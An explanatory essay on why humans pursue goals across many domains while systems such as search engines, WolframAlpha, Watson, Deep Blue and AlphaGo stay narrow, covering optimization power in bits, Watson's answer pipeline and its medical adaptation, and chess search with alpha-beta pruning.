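# Why humans can pursue goals across many domains while search engines and game programs cannot

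## The comparison between humans and narrow machines

A single person can pursue goals in many kinds of situations, such as cooking a meal, driving a car, arguing with a landlord or learning a new card game. Many computer programs beat people at one kind of task, such as chess or looking up facts, but can do nothing else. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science disagree about what accounts for this difference, and about how much of it remains now that newer AI systems handle far more tasks.

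In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter on what the word should mean, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) compared people with Watson, an IBM computer that beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and WolframAlpha, a website that computes answers from data its staff have curated. He wrote that both machines outdo people at the tasks they were built for, but that either would be helpless if put in a lake or left to find its own electricity. People have what he called "cross-domain goal-optimizing ability", which the two machines lack.

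He illustrated this with an example that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in October 2008. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither animal can do the other's work. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure inside to strengthen it. Yudkowsky put Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the same class as the bee and the beaver.

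In Muehlhauser's phrase, a domain is a class of problems that share rules, objects and possible actions, such as chess or cooking. Goal-optimizing means choosing actions that make outcomes ranked high by a goal more likely, as a commuter does when she checks the traffic before picking a road. An agent is a system that acts repeatedly on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. The commuter is an agent, and so, in a very simple way, is a thermostat that switches a heater on and off to keep a room at 20 degrees. Cross-domain ability means being able to reach goals in many domains, including ones for which nobody built or trained the system. A tourist who works out how to use the ticket machines in a foreign city has some of this ability. A narrow system, such as a pocket calculator, is competent only in the domain its makers prepared it for.

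The person who builds the honeycomb dam also relies on transfer, priors and a world model. Transfer is the use of something learned in one domain to do better in another, as when a cyclist learns quickly to ride a motorbike. A prior is an expectation about the world that a learner has before it meets the task, such as the dam-builder's assumption that water will push on the wall tomorrow as it does today. A world model is an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action. A cook uses one to predict that the milk will boil over if she leaves the flame high.

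People don't have to be good at everything for this comparison to hold. Yudkowsky observed that humans are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs, and the wiki article *General intelligence* adds that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is in an objective sense a much easier problem. The comparison is about how many domains people can learn that neither instinct nor an engineer prepared them for.

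### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to put a number on goal-optimizing, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the smaller the target the agent hit. Optimization power is the same share written in bits:

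optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

The logarithm counts how many times one has to halve the full set of outcomes to reach that share. A shopper who picks the best of eight melons gets a result in the top eighth, which scores 3 bits. If she picks the second best, two of the eight melons are at least as good, so she scores 2 bits. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, an agent that achieves the best one scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. The worst outcome scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a figure of 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

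Counting outcomes works only if they are equally likely. Otherwise, one adds up their probabilities, which requires knowing how likely each outcome would have been without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, includes these probabilities in the definition as a default distribution. A score of 2 bits then means that the chance of doing at least this well by default was one in four.

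The table compares a hypothetical chess program with a hypothetical person in three domains: winning at chess, making a good dinner from whatever is in the kitchen, and getting home from an unfamiliar town. Suppose each domain has 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The program has no influence on the dinner or the journey, so those outcomes are left to chance, and the table assigns it a middle-ranked outcome for each.

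| Domain | Program's outcome | Program's bits | Person's outcome | Person's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | best | 10 | 64th best | 4 |
| Cooking | 512th best | 1 | 16th best | 6 |
| Getting home | 512th best | 1 | 8th best | 7 |

At chess the program is 6 bits ahead, meaning it hit a target 64 times smaller than the person's. The person leads by 5 bits in the kitchen and 6 on the road. The program's scores of 1 bit are no evidence of skill, because an outcome drawn at random from 1,024 scores about 1.4 bits on average.

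The 2011 contrast is based on the pattern across the rows, not the column totals of 17 bits for the person and 12 for the program. Those totals depend entirely on which domains one lists, and adding more games that the program plays well would put it ahead. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky told a reader that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in some arbitrary domain.

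Bits are also a poor guide to how hard a task was. A commenter, Toby, set Yudkowsky two problems. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones or all zeros, so a correct answer scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce it. In the second, the ten million digits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but nearly everyone would call this problem harder. Yudkowsky replied that the string of ones looks easy only because a human reader has already found the short program in her head, without noticing the effort. A searcher that could only submit random strings, and was told only whether each one qualified, would find the song first.

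That is a fair reply, but it implies that difficulty depends on who is searching, which the measure leaves out. The number is most useful for comparing two systems on the same list of outcomes, as in the chess row of the table. Comparisons between rows require more care. Yudkowsky expected that for most real problems nobody could calculate the number exactly, and he offered it as a standard to reason with.

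### Kasparov's other way to win

The lower rows of the table matter even in a chess contest. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves per second and beat Kasparov under the rules of chess. Yudkowsky asked what would have happened if Kasparov could have used any means he liked, which would have included kicking the computer off the table.

Kasparov could kick the Deep Blue computer off its table. If the computer staying on the table and falling off are treated as equally likely outcomes, he needs only 1 bit of optimization to get the one he prefers. Deep Blue scores far more bits at chess, but it could not stop him, because its program could rank only board positions and choose only chess moves, and nothing in its software represented a table or a foot. A high score in one domain does not by itself let a system achieve goals in another.

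*General intelligence* describes the reverse case. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, could have improved its chances by having someone telephone Lee in the middle of the night, so that he came to the board tired. It could not form such a plan, because it planned only over legal Go moves. To choose the telephone call, a planner has to know how phones work, that people wake up to answer them, and that tired people play worse. If it lacks any one of these facts, the other two are useless. Narrowness therefore limits a system even when its goal lies within its own domain, because success at real-world goals, including winning a board game, usually depends on causes in several domains, and a narrow system can influence only a few of them.

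Animals have the same weakness. A tiger steers events quite well inside its own domain. It will follow a person who runs and wait under the tree of a person who climbs. But a person could defeat it with poisoned meat, Yudkowsky's example of a tactic outside that domain.

One problem with the Kasparov example is that Kasparov has a leg, while Deep Blue had no means of moving anything. A program without such means would still go off the table, even if it understood tables and feet perfectly. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the more general point that a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and a power supply, but no way to affect the world, would steer nothing and get no credit for its thinking under this measure. A low score can therefore come from a lack of understanding or a lack of means. Deep Blue lacked both, and the example does not show which one made it fail.

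### Why Yudkowsky divides by resources

Money, like legs, is a means of reaching goals. Muehlhauser wrote that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could reach many more goals in many more places, but he doubted that anyone would call him more intelligent for it. A reader of Yudkowsky's gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, though he is no more intelligent than before.

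Yudkowsky's remedy, which Muehlhauser adopted, was to divide:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Yudkowsky called the result efficient cross-domain optimization. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the reasoning in its simplest form. If two agents are equally able to get what they want, but one needs far fewer resources to do it, that one is acting more intelligently.

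The division also takes care of blind search. A system that tries outcomes at random needs 1,024 tries on average before it hits the best one in 1,024, and about a million before it reaches 20 bits. Each further bit doubles the bill. Per try, its score falls from about 0.01 bits on the easier target to about 0.00002 on the harder one. Without the division, and with unlimited time, such a system would earn full marks, which was one of the complaints in *How to measure optimisation power*. (The reply there was that a real system with a deadline would run out of time and score nothing, so its achievements already reflect its limits. That holds for a particular machine in a particular place, and it does not help anyone who wants to compare two methods.)

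Yudkowsky used evolution as an example of an inefficient optimizer. It produced both bees and beavers, so it works across domains, but it did so through millions of trials on real animals. A person designing a dam can skip nearly all of those trials because she reasons about whole classes of dams at once.

Nobody has supplied a unit for the fraction's denominator, the resources used. Money, time, energy and computing hardware all count as resources, but there is no agreed rate for converting one into another. It is also unclear whose resources to count. A chess program uses little electricity, but its programmers spent years on it, and a human cook spent years growing up and learning. MIRI called the definition imprecise and offered it as a working one. A later essay, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, written to accompany a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that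 there is still no mature formal theory of generality. The fraction explains why a gift of ten billion dollars should not count as intelligence, but nobody has used it to calculate a score for Watson or anyone else.

### New tasks, unfamiliar places and electricity

Muehlhauser's remark about the lake and the electricity combined three claims: that the machines cannot take on new kinds of task, that they cannot act in unfamiliar physical places, and that they cannot keep themselves powered. These limitations do not have to occur together. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charging dock when its battery runs low, but it cannot learn chess. A person with near-total paralysis may depend on others for every meal and still learn a language or write a book.

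The claim about new tasks concerns learning and reasoning, and it is the one that the examples of the bee and the beaver support. It was plainly right for the machines of 2011. Wolfram (2011), in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, described most of the work on WolframAlpha as adding knowledge one area at a time, so the system covered a new domain when its staff built it in. By his account, IBM mainly tuned a statistical matching procedure, with special rules for situations that come up in *Jeopardy!*. Deep Blue could not even play checkers, a simpler game on the same board. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* points out that people, by contrast, cope with cities and outer space, for which evolution cannot have prepared them. The companion essay to Yudkowsky and Soares's book usefully proposes asking how much a system learns, as distinct from how much it knows. Watson and WolframAlpha had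 a great deal of knowledge when they were introduced to the public, but neither could learn a new trade on its own.

IBM Research (2010) explained before the *Jeopardy!* broadcast that Watson could neither see nor hear, and that it would receive the clues as text messages over a network. According to a transcript of the programme from MIT OpenCourseWare, the glowing globe that viewers saw behind a lectern was an avatar, and the real machine was next door. It consisted of ten racks of servers, cooled by two very large refrigeration units. Watson's only physical act in the game was to press a button, according to TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*.

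Watson ran on ten racks of servers, which would fail at once if dropped in a lake. Even the most brilliant planning program would fail if it were running on them, and a human brain without a body would do no better. IBM had no reason to give Watson a body, so the part of its helplessness that comes from lacking one is very weak evidence about how well it could reason. A fairer test would give Watson and a person in a sealed room the same written description of someone in difficulty in a lake, and ask each of them what the swimmer should do. Watson would very probably have failed this test too, because its makers designed it to return short answers to quiz clues and not to make plans, but that failure would have come from facing a new kind of task rather than from being in water.

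The difference between a system's reasoning and its means of acting has become more important since 2011, because engineers now often build the two separately. A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on very varied data that people use for many tasks, such as drafting a letter or repairing a spreadsheet formula, without rebuilding it. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In an ordinary chat application, the harness passes on a user's photograph, keeps a record of earlier conversations and runs the model's web searches. Engineers can connect the same model to a keyboard, a camera or a robot arm. A model that can do very little with one harness may work quite well with another, and a failure in the physical world may come from either the model or the harness.

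To find its own electricity, a system also needs a way to notice that its supply is at risk, a way to secure another, and a goal that gives it a reason to do so. Watson's software ranked candidate answers to quiz clues and had no goal of staying on. The comparison also overstates how self-sufficient people are. Very few could generate their own electricity, and most city dwellers could not grow their own food. They stay alive by paying others and relying on the laws and institutions that make payment work. A fair test would have to allow the machine a bank account and someone willing to sell it power, which returns to Muehlhauser's point about the ten billion dollars.

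*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper on uneven machine abilities, cautions that errors on some tasks do not by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that excellent results on one type of task do not warrant conclusions about others. So neither Watson's victory nor how it would fare in a lake was evidence of whether it could do anything else.

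Researchers disagree about why people can take on so many new tasks. Some think humans have a single general capacity for learning new domains and planning across them, and that other animals have much less of it. Others think human ability is a collection of specialised skills that looks general mostly because people measure generality by what people do. Still others attribute this breadth to culture, which gives each person a stock of methods that nobody could have worked out alone in one lifetime.

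## How search engines, WolframAlpha and Watson find answers

Whichever of these accounts of human breadth is right, the machines of 2011 were narrow for a more concrete reason, which is how their makers built them. A search engine finds pages, WolframAlpha runs calculations, and Watson collects possible answers to a clue and scores them. Each does the same thing with every subject, though all three look much broader than a chess program because they cover so many subjects, from opera to astronomy.

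### Crawling, indexing and ranking

A search engine of that period did most of its work before anyone typed a query. A program called a crawler downloaded a page, collected its links, downloaded the pages they led to, and repeated this for billions of pages. Other programs then built an index like the one at the back of a book. The entry for "airport" listed the pages that contained the word and its positions on each page.

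For each query, the engine fetched the list of pages containing each word and looked for pages that appeared on all or most of the lists. A query such as "largest airport Chicago" could match millions of pages, so the quality of the results depended mostly on how the engine ranked them. A page scored higher if the query words appeared in its title or close together in its text. Rare words counted for more than common ones, because a page that contains "O'Hare" is much more likely to be relevant than one that contains only "largest".

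Search engines also used links to score pages. Google's version, PageRank, counts a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that many other pages link to. A page's score can be calculated as the share of time a reader would spend on it if she clicked links at random forever. Suppose the web has only three pages. Page A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Half of the reader's visits to A lead to B, so B gets half as many visits as A. C gets the other half of A's traffic and all of B's, so it gets as many visits as A. The shares are therefore 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. In the full version, the reader also jumps to a random page now and then, so that she can't get trapped in a group of pages with no link leading out.

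None of these steps requires the engine to work out what a page means. It processes a page about poisonous mushrooms the same way as a page about chess openings. The user has to read the pages, judge which to believe and act on what she learns, and those are the parts of the job that differ between domains.

### Jeopardy! clues in a search box

Wolfram tested how well search engines alone could answer *Jeopardy!* clues. His staff randomly selected clues from the roughly 200,000 that had aired and entered them into several search engines, excluding websites about the show. *Google Would Beat Bing At Jeopardy, Says Wolfram*, a post by destinyland on the technology site Slashdot, reports that the right answer appeared on the first page of results for 69% of the clues on Google, 68% on Ask and 63% on Bing. The post quotes correct-answer rates of 60% for an average human contestant and 79% for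 Ken Jennings, one of the two champions Watson later beat.

That comparison overstates how well the search engines did, because a contestant has to give the answer, while a page of results only has to contain it anywhere in the titles and snippets. When Wolfram's staff took the title of the first result as the engine's answer, the best engines were right about 20% of the time.

Most of the difficulty lies in the gap between those two figures. One *Jeopardy!* clue asked for the Semitic language with a dialect that developed into Maltese. Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* points out that Google might return pages on the origins of Maltese, where a person would soon find the word "Arabic". In *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, Lieberman (2011) called working out what counts as an answer the central problem, and suggested that readers type the clues into Google at home to get a feel for it.

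Even so, 20% was better than IBM's first attempt. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the main technical account of the machine, describes a four-week effort to adapt PIQUANT, an older IBM question-answering program. PIQUANT had been among the top three to five systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where researchers compare such programs every year, but it answered only 13% of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since Wolfram's search engines had the whole web and PIQUANT had a local collection of documents. But that collection contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, so PIQUANT's trouble was mostly in finding and recognising them.

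### WolframAlpha's calculations

WolframAlpha computes answers instead of searching for documents. It first translates the user's question into a formal expression that a computer can evaluate. For example, a question about how much the population of France grew between 1980 and 2000 should become an instruction to subtract the 1980 population from the 2000 population and divide the difference by the 1980 population. WolframAlpha then fetches the two numbers from its own data, does the arithmetic and displays the result with tables and charts. Wolfram stressed that most of the answers it computes have never been written down before. WolframAlpha has an advantage on such questions because a search engine can only find pages that someone has already written.

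The drawback of WolframAlpha is that people have to prepare its data. MIT Technology Review's *Search Me* describes an employee sorting foods into groups, so that a query about "milk" returns an average over the different kinds while "skim milk" returns a specific figure. The company tried to speed this up by automatically extracting facts from ordinary text, but Wolfram said this was 80% accurate at best. His staff mostly used the results as raw material for experts to check.

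WolframAlpha's other weak point is translating English questions into formal queries. MIT Technology Review's *Wolfram Alpha vs. Google* (2009) put readers' questions to the system shortly before its launch. It gave the distance to the sun but had no answer when asked how many solar systems the Milky Way contains. Asked for the growth of the French population between 1980 and 2000, it returned 0.419 percent, labelled as an estimate for 2005. When the magazine asked for the population in each of the two years, it returned the right numbers. The system therefore had the data to answer the original question and must have mistranslated it.

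A reader of Wolfram's essay had a similar experience when he asked whether the Atlantic or the Pacific has the greater area. WolframAlpha ignored the first half of the question and showed a general comparison of the two oceans. Taliesin Beynon, who worked for Wolfram, replied that the system tries to interpret the whole question and, if that fails, shows whatever it has about the topic. He considered this better than Watson's method of picking out a few clues and ignoring the rest. Watson had once answered "Reinstate 2", presumably because it had copied a definition's number along with a word from a dictionary.

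Beynon had a point about accuracy, but his method would have done very badly at *Jeopardy!*. WolframAlpha had entries for about three quarters of the people, places and things in the clues, but an entry is little use if the system can't formalise the question. IBM's researchers found that looking up the answer in a curated database worked for fewer than 2% of clues. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they counted 2,500 kinds of answer, such as "city", "novel" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. Preparing data for only the common kinds would have missed most clues, so IBM built a machine that works from ordinary text.

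### How Watson arrived at Toronto

Watson won on January 14, 2011, after almost four years of work, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. The show aired a month later. Watson made its best-known mistake in the final round of the first of the two games, called Final Jeopardy. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare, named for a navy pilot, and Midway. Both human players answered correctly, but Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

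By then IBM had filled Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. Another program had added to this collection by finding related web pages and keeping the most informative passages. Watson was not connected to the web during the game.

Watson first analyzed the clue with a set of programs that worked out its grammar and looked for a word indicating what kind of thing the answer is. In a clue about "this maneuver", the word is "maneuver". About 12% of clues have no such word, including the airport clue, which has only "its". Only the category title stated that the answer had to be a city in the United States. Other programs checked whether a clue contained several facts that could be looked up separately. The airport clue does, since the hero and the battle are unlikely to appear in the same sentence of an encyclopedia.

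Next, Watson generated candidates. It ran many searches with several different search engines and collected document titles, along with names from the passages they returned, which normally produced several hundred candidates. IBM tuned this step so that the right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. Watson had practically no chance on the rest. CIO Insight's *IBM’s Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reports that Chicago finished as Watson's second choice, so it must have been among the candidates. A quick filter then reduced the list to about a hundred.

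Watson used most of its computation to score evidence. For each remaining candidate, it searched again for passages that contained both the candidate and words from the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then graded these passages. Some counted the words a passage shared with the clue, which can be badly misleading. *Clinical Decision Support*, a set of IBM slides (Kohn, 2012), gives the example of a clue saying that in May 1898 Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India. A sentence about a man called Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal, shares nearly all the important words, though Gary is not the explorer.

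Other scorers compared grammatical structure. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, Watson found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Both names appear in the sentence, so counting matching words couldn't separate them. A scorer that compared who did what to whom gave Nixon the higher score. A date scorer ruled out Thoreau as a tax collector in 1594 because he was born in 1817. When the answer had to be an Asian city, a geography scorer favoured Beijing over Sydney.

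That last scorer could have eliminated Toronto if the clue analysis had established that the answer must be a city in the United States. As far as Ferrucci could tell afterwards, the words "U.S. city" in the clue itself would have given American cities more weight. Some misleading evidence also favoured Toronto. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* mentions a small Toronto in Illinois and the Canadian Toronto's American League baseball team. One of the Canadian city's airports is named after Billy Bishop, a First World War flying ace, so texts about the airport probably share quite a few words with the clue.

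Watson then had to combine all these scores. It first merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and then applied weights that it had learned from old clues with known answers. A much simplified version with two scorers and invented weights looks like this:

total = 1 × word overlap + 3 × grammatical match − 2

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The second line converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Nixon and Ford both score 0.9 for word overlap, but Nixon scores 0.8 for grammatical match and Ford only 0.1. Nixon's total is then 1.3, which gives a confidence of 79%, and Ford's is −0.8, which gives 31%. If grammatical match had been a poor guide on past clues, training would have given it a weight lower than 3, and the two confidence scores would be closer. Watson used a hierarchy of such models, with different ones for different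 types of clue.

The weights also explain the mistake. *Jeopardy!* categories are often jokes, such as "tutu much" for clues about ballet, and Ferrucci said that they only weakly suggest what the answer will be. Watson therefore gave the category little influence, which was sensible on average but not here. A person can tell from the words alone that "U.S. Cities" isn't a joke, and takes it as a condition that every answer has to meet. Watson treated it as one piece of evidence among many, and the other evidence outweighed it.

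### When to press the button

On an ordinary clue Watson would have kept quiet, as the five question marks stood for very low confidence. In *Jeopardy!* a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. With a confidence of p, a player who buzzes on a $1,000 clue can expect to gain

p × 1,000 − (1 − p) × 1,000 dollars

which is more than zero only if p is above one half. At a confidence of 32% the expected result is a loss of $360. Watson compared its confidence with a threshold of this kind, which it adjusted to the state of the game. Final Jeopardy, however, requires an answer from everyone. So does a Daily Double, a hidden clue on which only the player who finds it may answer. On one of those Watson guessed correctly with a confidence of 32%, as Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* reports.

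Players place their Final Jeopardy bets after they see the category but before they see the clue. Uncertainty about its answer therefore can't explain why Watson bet only $947 on the airport clue, although the same article quotes a claim that it does. The bet must have come from the category and the scores. Watson had $36,681 at the time, and its nearest opponent had $5,400.

Good confidence estimates help a great deal in this game. Suppose a system can answer 40 out of 100 clues correctly and attempts only the 50 it is most confident about. If its confidence scores were perfect, those 50 would include all 40, and it would be right on 80% of its attempts. It would be right on only 40% if the scores were uninformative, however few clues it attempted. By 2010 Watson was about 85% correct when it answered the 70% of clues it was most confident about. Past winners had typically been right on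 85 to 95% of the clues they answered, but they got to answer only 40 to 50% of all clues because they had to be faster than two opponents.

An early version of Watson took two hours per clue on a single processor, and IBM cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, Watson buzzed in by moving a robotic finger after it received an electronic signal that the buzzers were live. IBM maintained that this method was fair, but it means the final scores exaggerate how much more Watson could answer than the two champions, because when all three could answer a clue, the money went to whoever pressed first.

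### Goals, actions and unfamiliar rules

Neither a search engine nor WolframAlpha has a goal that outlasts a query. The procedure ends when the results are displayed. If they don't help, the user has to notice and try different words. Search companies used records of clicks to improve later rankings, but their engineers decided what counted as an improvement.

Watson was a partial exception, because it pursued a goal for the length of a match. A good bet on a Daily Double depends on how it will affect the outcome of the whole game, so IBM gave Watson statistical models of its opponents and of how games develop. IBM also trained Watson's betting and choice of clues partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. Search Engine Land's *Could Google Play Jeopardy Like IBM’s Watson?* notes that Google could find many of the answers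 but had no means of playing the game. Watson had a world model that covered its own actions, which were choosing a square, buzzing, answering and betting, but the model contained little besides scores, clue values and the likely behaviour of two opponents.

The part of Watson that found the answers had no such model of the things the clues were about. For one clue, contestants had to name the anatomical oddity of the American gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg. Watson answered "leg". Ferrucci attributed the mistake to the word "oddity", because recognising an oddity in a body requires some idea of what bodies are normally like. Lieberman added that when Watson finds a sentence in its collection, it can't tell whether someone wrote the fact down because it is typical or because it is unusual.

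A type of clue that Watson never had to face shows its narrowness better than either mistake. In a category called "Decode the Postal Codes", the host explains that each clue is a word made up of two postal abbreviations, and that players must name the states. The word "vain", for example, gives Virginia and Indiana. Human contestants can play by the rule as soon as they hear it. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out all clues that needed a spoken explanation, as well as those with pictures or sound. IBM's team could write special routines in advance for puzzles that recur on the show, such as pairs of rhyming words, but not for a new rule that the host introduced during the game.

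In 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues tried Watson on questions from the TREC evaluations, which are worded more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. With no adaptation it got 51% right, slightly more than PIQUANT and another program, both designed for those questions, had scored in earlier years. After IBM retrained the weights and added components specific to TREC, Watson reached 67%. That counts as transfer, but it was a less demanding test than medicine, because both tasks consist of finding a short factual answer in a large collection of text.

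### From quiz show to hospital

IBM's method for moving Watson into a new field relied on people at every stage. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes a cycle in which engineers train the system on sample questions from the field and run it on questions it hasn't seen. Experts in the field check the output, partly because Watson sometimes finds a correct answer that is missing from the answer key. Researchers then sort the errors into classes, estimate how much eliminating each class would improve accuracy, and invent new methods for the most promising ones. Ferrucci and Brown called inventing new methods the most expensive part, and expected this part to shrink as the stock of methods grew.

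To adapt Watson to medicine, the team made three kinds of change, according to slides by someone who helped to train it, hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. The team added content, including the *Merck Manual* and study guides from the American College of Physicians, and wrote new programs to analyse medical language. It also retrained the weights on 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz the college runs for trainee doctors. A typical question is which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease, and the answer is the APC gene.

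IBM's team reported the results in the journal article *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!*, which William Hersh, a specialist in medical information systems, summarised in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine* (2013). On 188 questions that Watson hadn't seen, the unadapted system had the correct answer among its top ten for 49%, and the fully adapted one for 77%. Including the correct answer in a list of ten is much easier than giving the single answer that *Jeopardy!* demands.

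Hersh was not very impressed. When he typed the article's three sample questions into Google, the top result contained the correct answer each time. IBM hadn't compared Watson with any search engine, published the 188 questions, or tested whether the system changed what a doctor decided. The study also stayed close to the task for which IBM had built Watson, since Doctor's Dilemma is, in Hersh's description, "somewhat like Jeopardy!"

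Hospital work is much less like a quiz. The slides hosted by NIST list what the team found in real patient records. Doctors had repeatedly pasted in the same passages, used inconsistent abbreviations, and added problems to a patient's list that nobody later removed, so the lists often contradicted themselves. Watson also had no way to represent symptoms that change over time, which are a large part of what a doctor watches for. The team hoped to supplement the textbooks with a simulation of human physiology, which would give Watson a world model of the patient, including some account of how a disease affects the rest of the body.

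IBM narrowed its aims accordingly. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School* reported that the company was trying to produce an expert on a few types of cancer, and had no plans for a general practitioner or even an all-round cancer specialist. One of Watson's trainers told the magazine that the training was "nothing close to a plug and play".

The best-known attempt to use Watson in a hospital was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In 2012 the hospital began using Watson to build a program that would advise cancer doctors, starting with leukaemia. The project stopped in 2016. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes the hospital, found that it had cost more than $62 million and that doctors had never used the program in routine treatment. MD Anderson had meanwhile switched to a new electronic records system, and nobody had connected the program to it.

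The audit covered contracts and payments, and explicitly gave no opinion on how well the software worked. Poor management may account for much of the failure, so the failure is weak evidence about Watson's medical ability. It is stronger evidence of how much Watson depended on people to adapt it. A doctor learns to use new record software within weeks, but adapting Watson to it required another engineering project.

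By 2026, IBM had sold its Watson health business, which now operates as Merative, and had moved the Watson name to watsonx, a platform for AI models. Search engines and WolframAlpha were still in use, alongside general-purpose models that answer many of the same questions.

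## How game programs choose moves

Watson made only a few decisions about its own actions, such as when to buzz and how much to bet. A chess program mainly makes such decisions, choosing a move, waiting for the reply and choosing again until the game is over. Unlike a search engine, it pursues a goal through a long series of actions, and some later programs learned to do this without studying human games. These later programs were still narrow, though hand-written knowledge explains the narrowness of only the earlier ones.

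### Deep Blue's search

Chess programs of Deep Blue's generation had two main parts. A search function worked out what could happen over the next several moves, and an evaluation function scored each position the search reached. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, Plaat (2020) finds this design in a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

The search assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. A score of +1 means White is ahead by about a pawn, and −1 means Black is.

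| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | skipped | skipped | at most −2 |
| C | +4 | 0 | skipped | at most 0 |

Move A is worth +1, because Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. The program then scores Black's first reply to move B, which leads to −2. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −2 and move A gives White +1. For the same reason, it can stop scoring move C after the second reply. The program has scored six positions instead of nine, and it is certain to choose the same move as it would after scoring all nine.

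This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, skips more positions when the search looks at the strongest replies first. If the reply worth 0 had come first under move C, the program would have needed to score only five positions. The savings grow quickly with depth. With 35 legal moves in each position, roughly typical of chess, there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four half-moves (two by each side). With perfect ordering, a program needs to score only 2,449 of the resulting positions. Programs approximate this ordering by searching to a shallow depth first and using the results to order the moves for a deeper search.

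Deep Blue combined pruning with special hardware. It averaged 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the 1997 match, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the main technical account by three of its builders. Slides about the chip for the Hot Chips conference describe 30 computers with 16 chess chips each and give an average of 200 million. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compared the higher figure with 2 positions per second for a human player. The lower figure is the better guide to the match because it comes from the games played there.

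In three minutes, Deep Blue could look about 12 half-moves ahead in every line. At 126 million positions per second, examining every sequence of that length would take more than 800 years without pruning and about half a minute with perfect pruning. Most of Deep Blue's depth therefore came from its pruning algorithm rather than its speed.

Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. If a search stops just after White's queen takes a defended pawn, White appears to be a pawn ahead, although Black can take the queen on the next move. Campbell and colleagues list a strong emphasis on such search extensions among the reasons for Deep Blue's success.

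### The evaluation function

Deep Blue relied on human knowledge of chess to score the position at the end of each line of moves. Its chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on a file with no pawns in its way or a king with few defenders. Each feature had a value, and the evaluation function combined these values into a score. In a simplified example with invented values, White might be a pawn ahead (+1) and have a well-placed rook (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.6), for a total of +0.7.

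The engineers set most of these values by hand, with help from grandmasters. According to the Hot Chips slides, they aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They also made it possible to attach extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996. The program did not learn from the defeat. Its engineers redesigned the chip and added features before the rematch in May 1997, which Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. The pruning would have carried over to checkers, since it works for any two-player game of this type, but the 8,000 features would not, because checkers has no rooks and no king to protect.

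### AlphaZero's self-play

In the board game Go, a player often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody managed to write an evaluation function good enough to make the Deep Blue approach work. Plaat describes how Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the need for one. In its simplest form, the program plays many random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. With this method, Go programs reached the level of strong amateurs. DeepMind then combined the search with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016.

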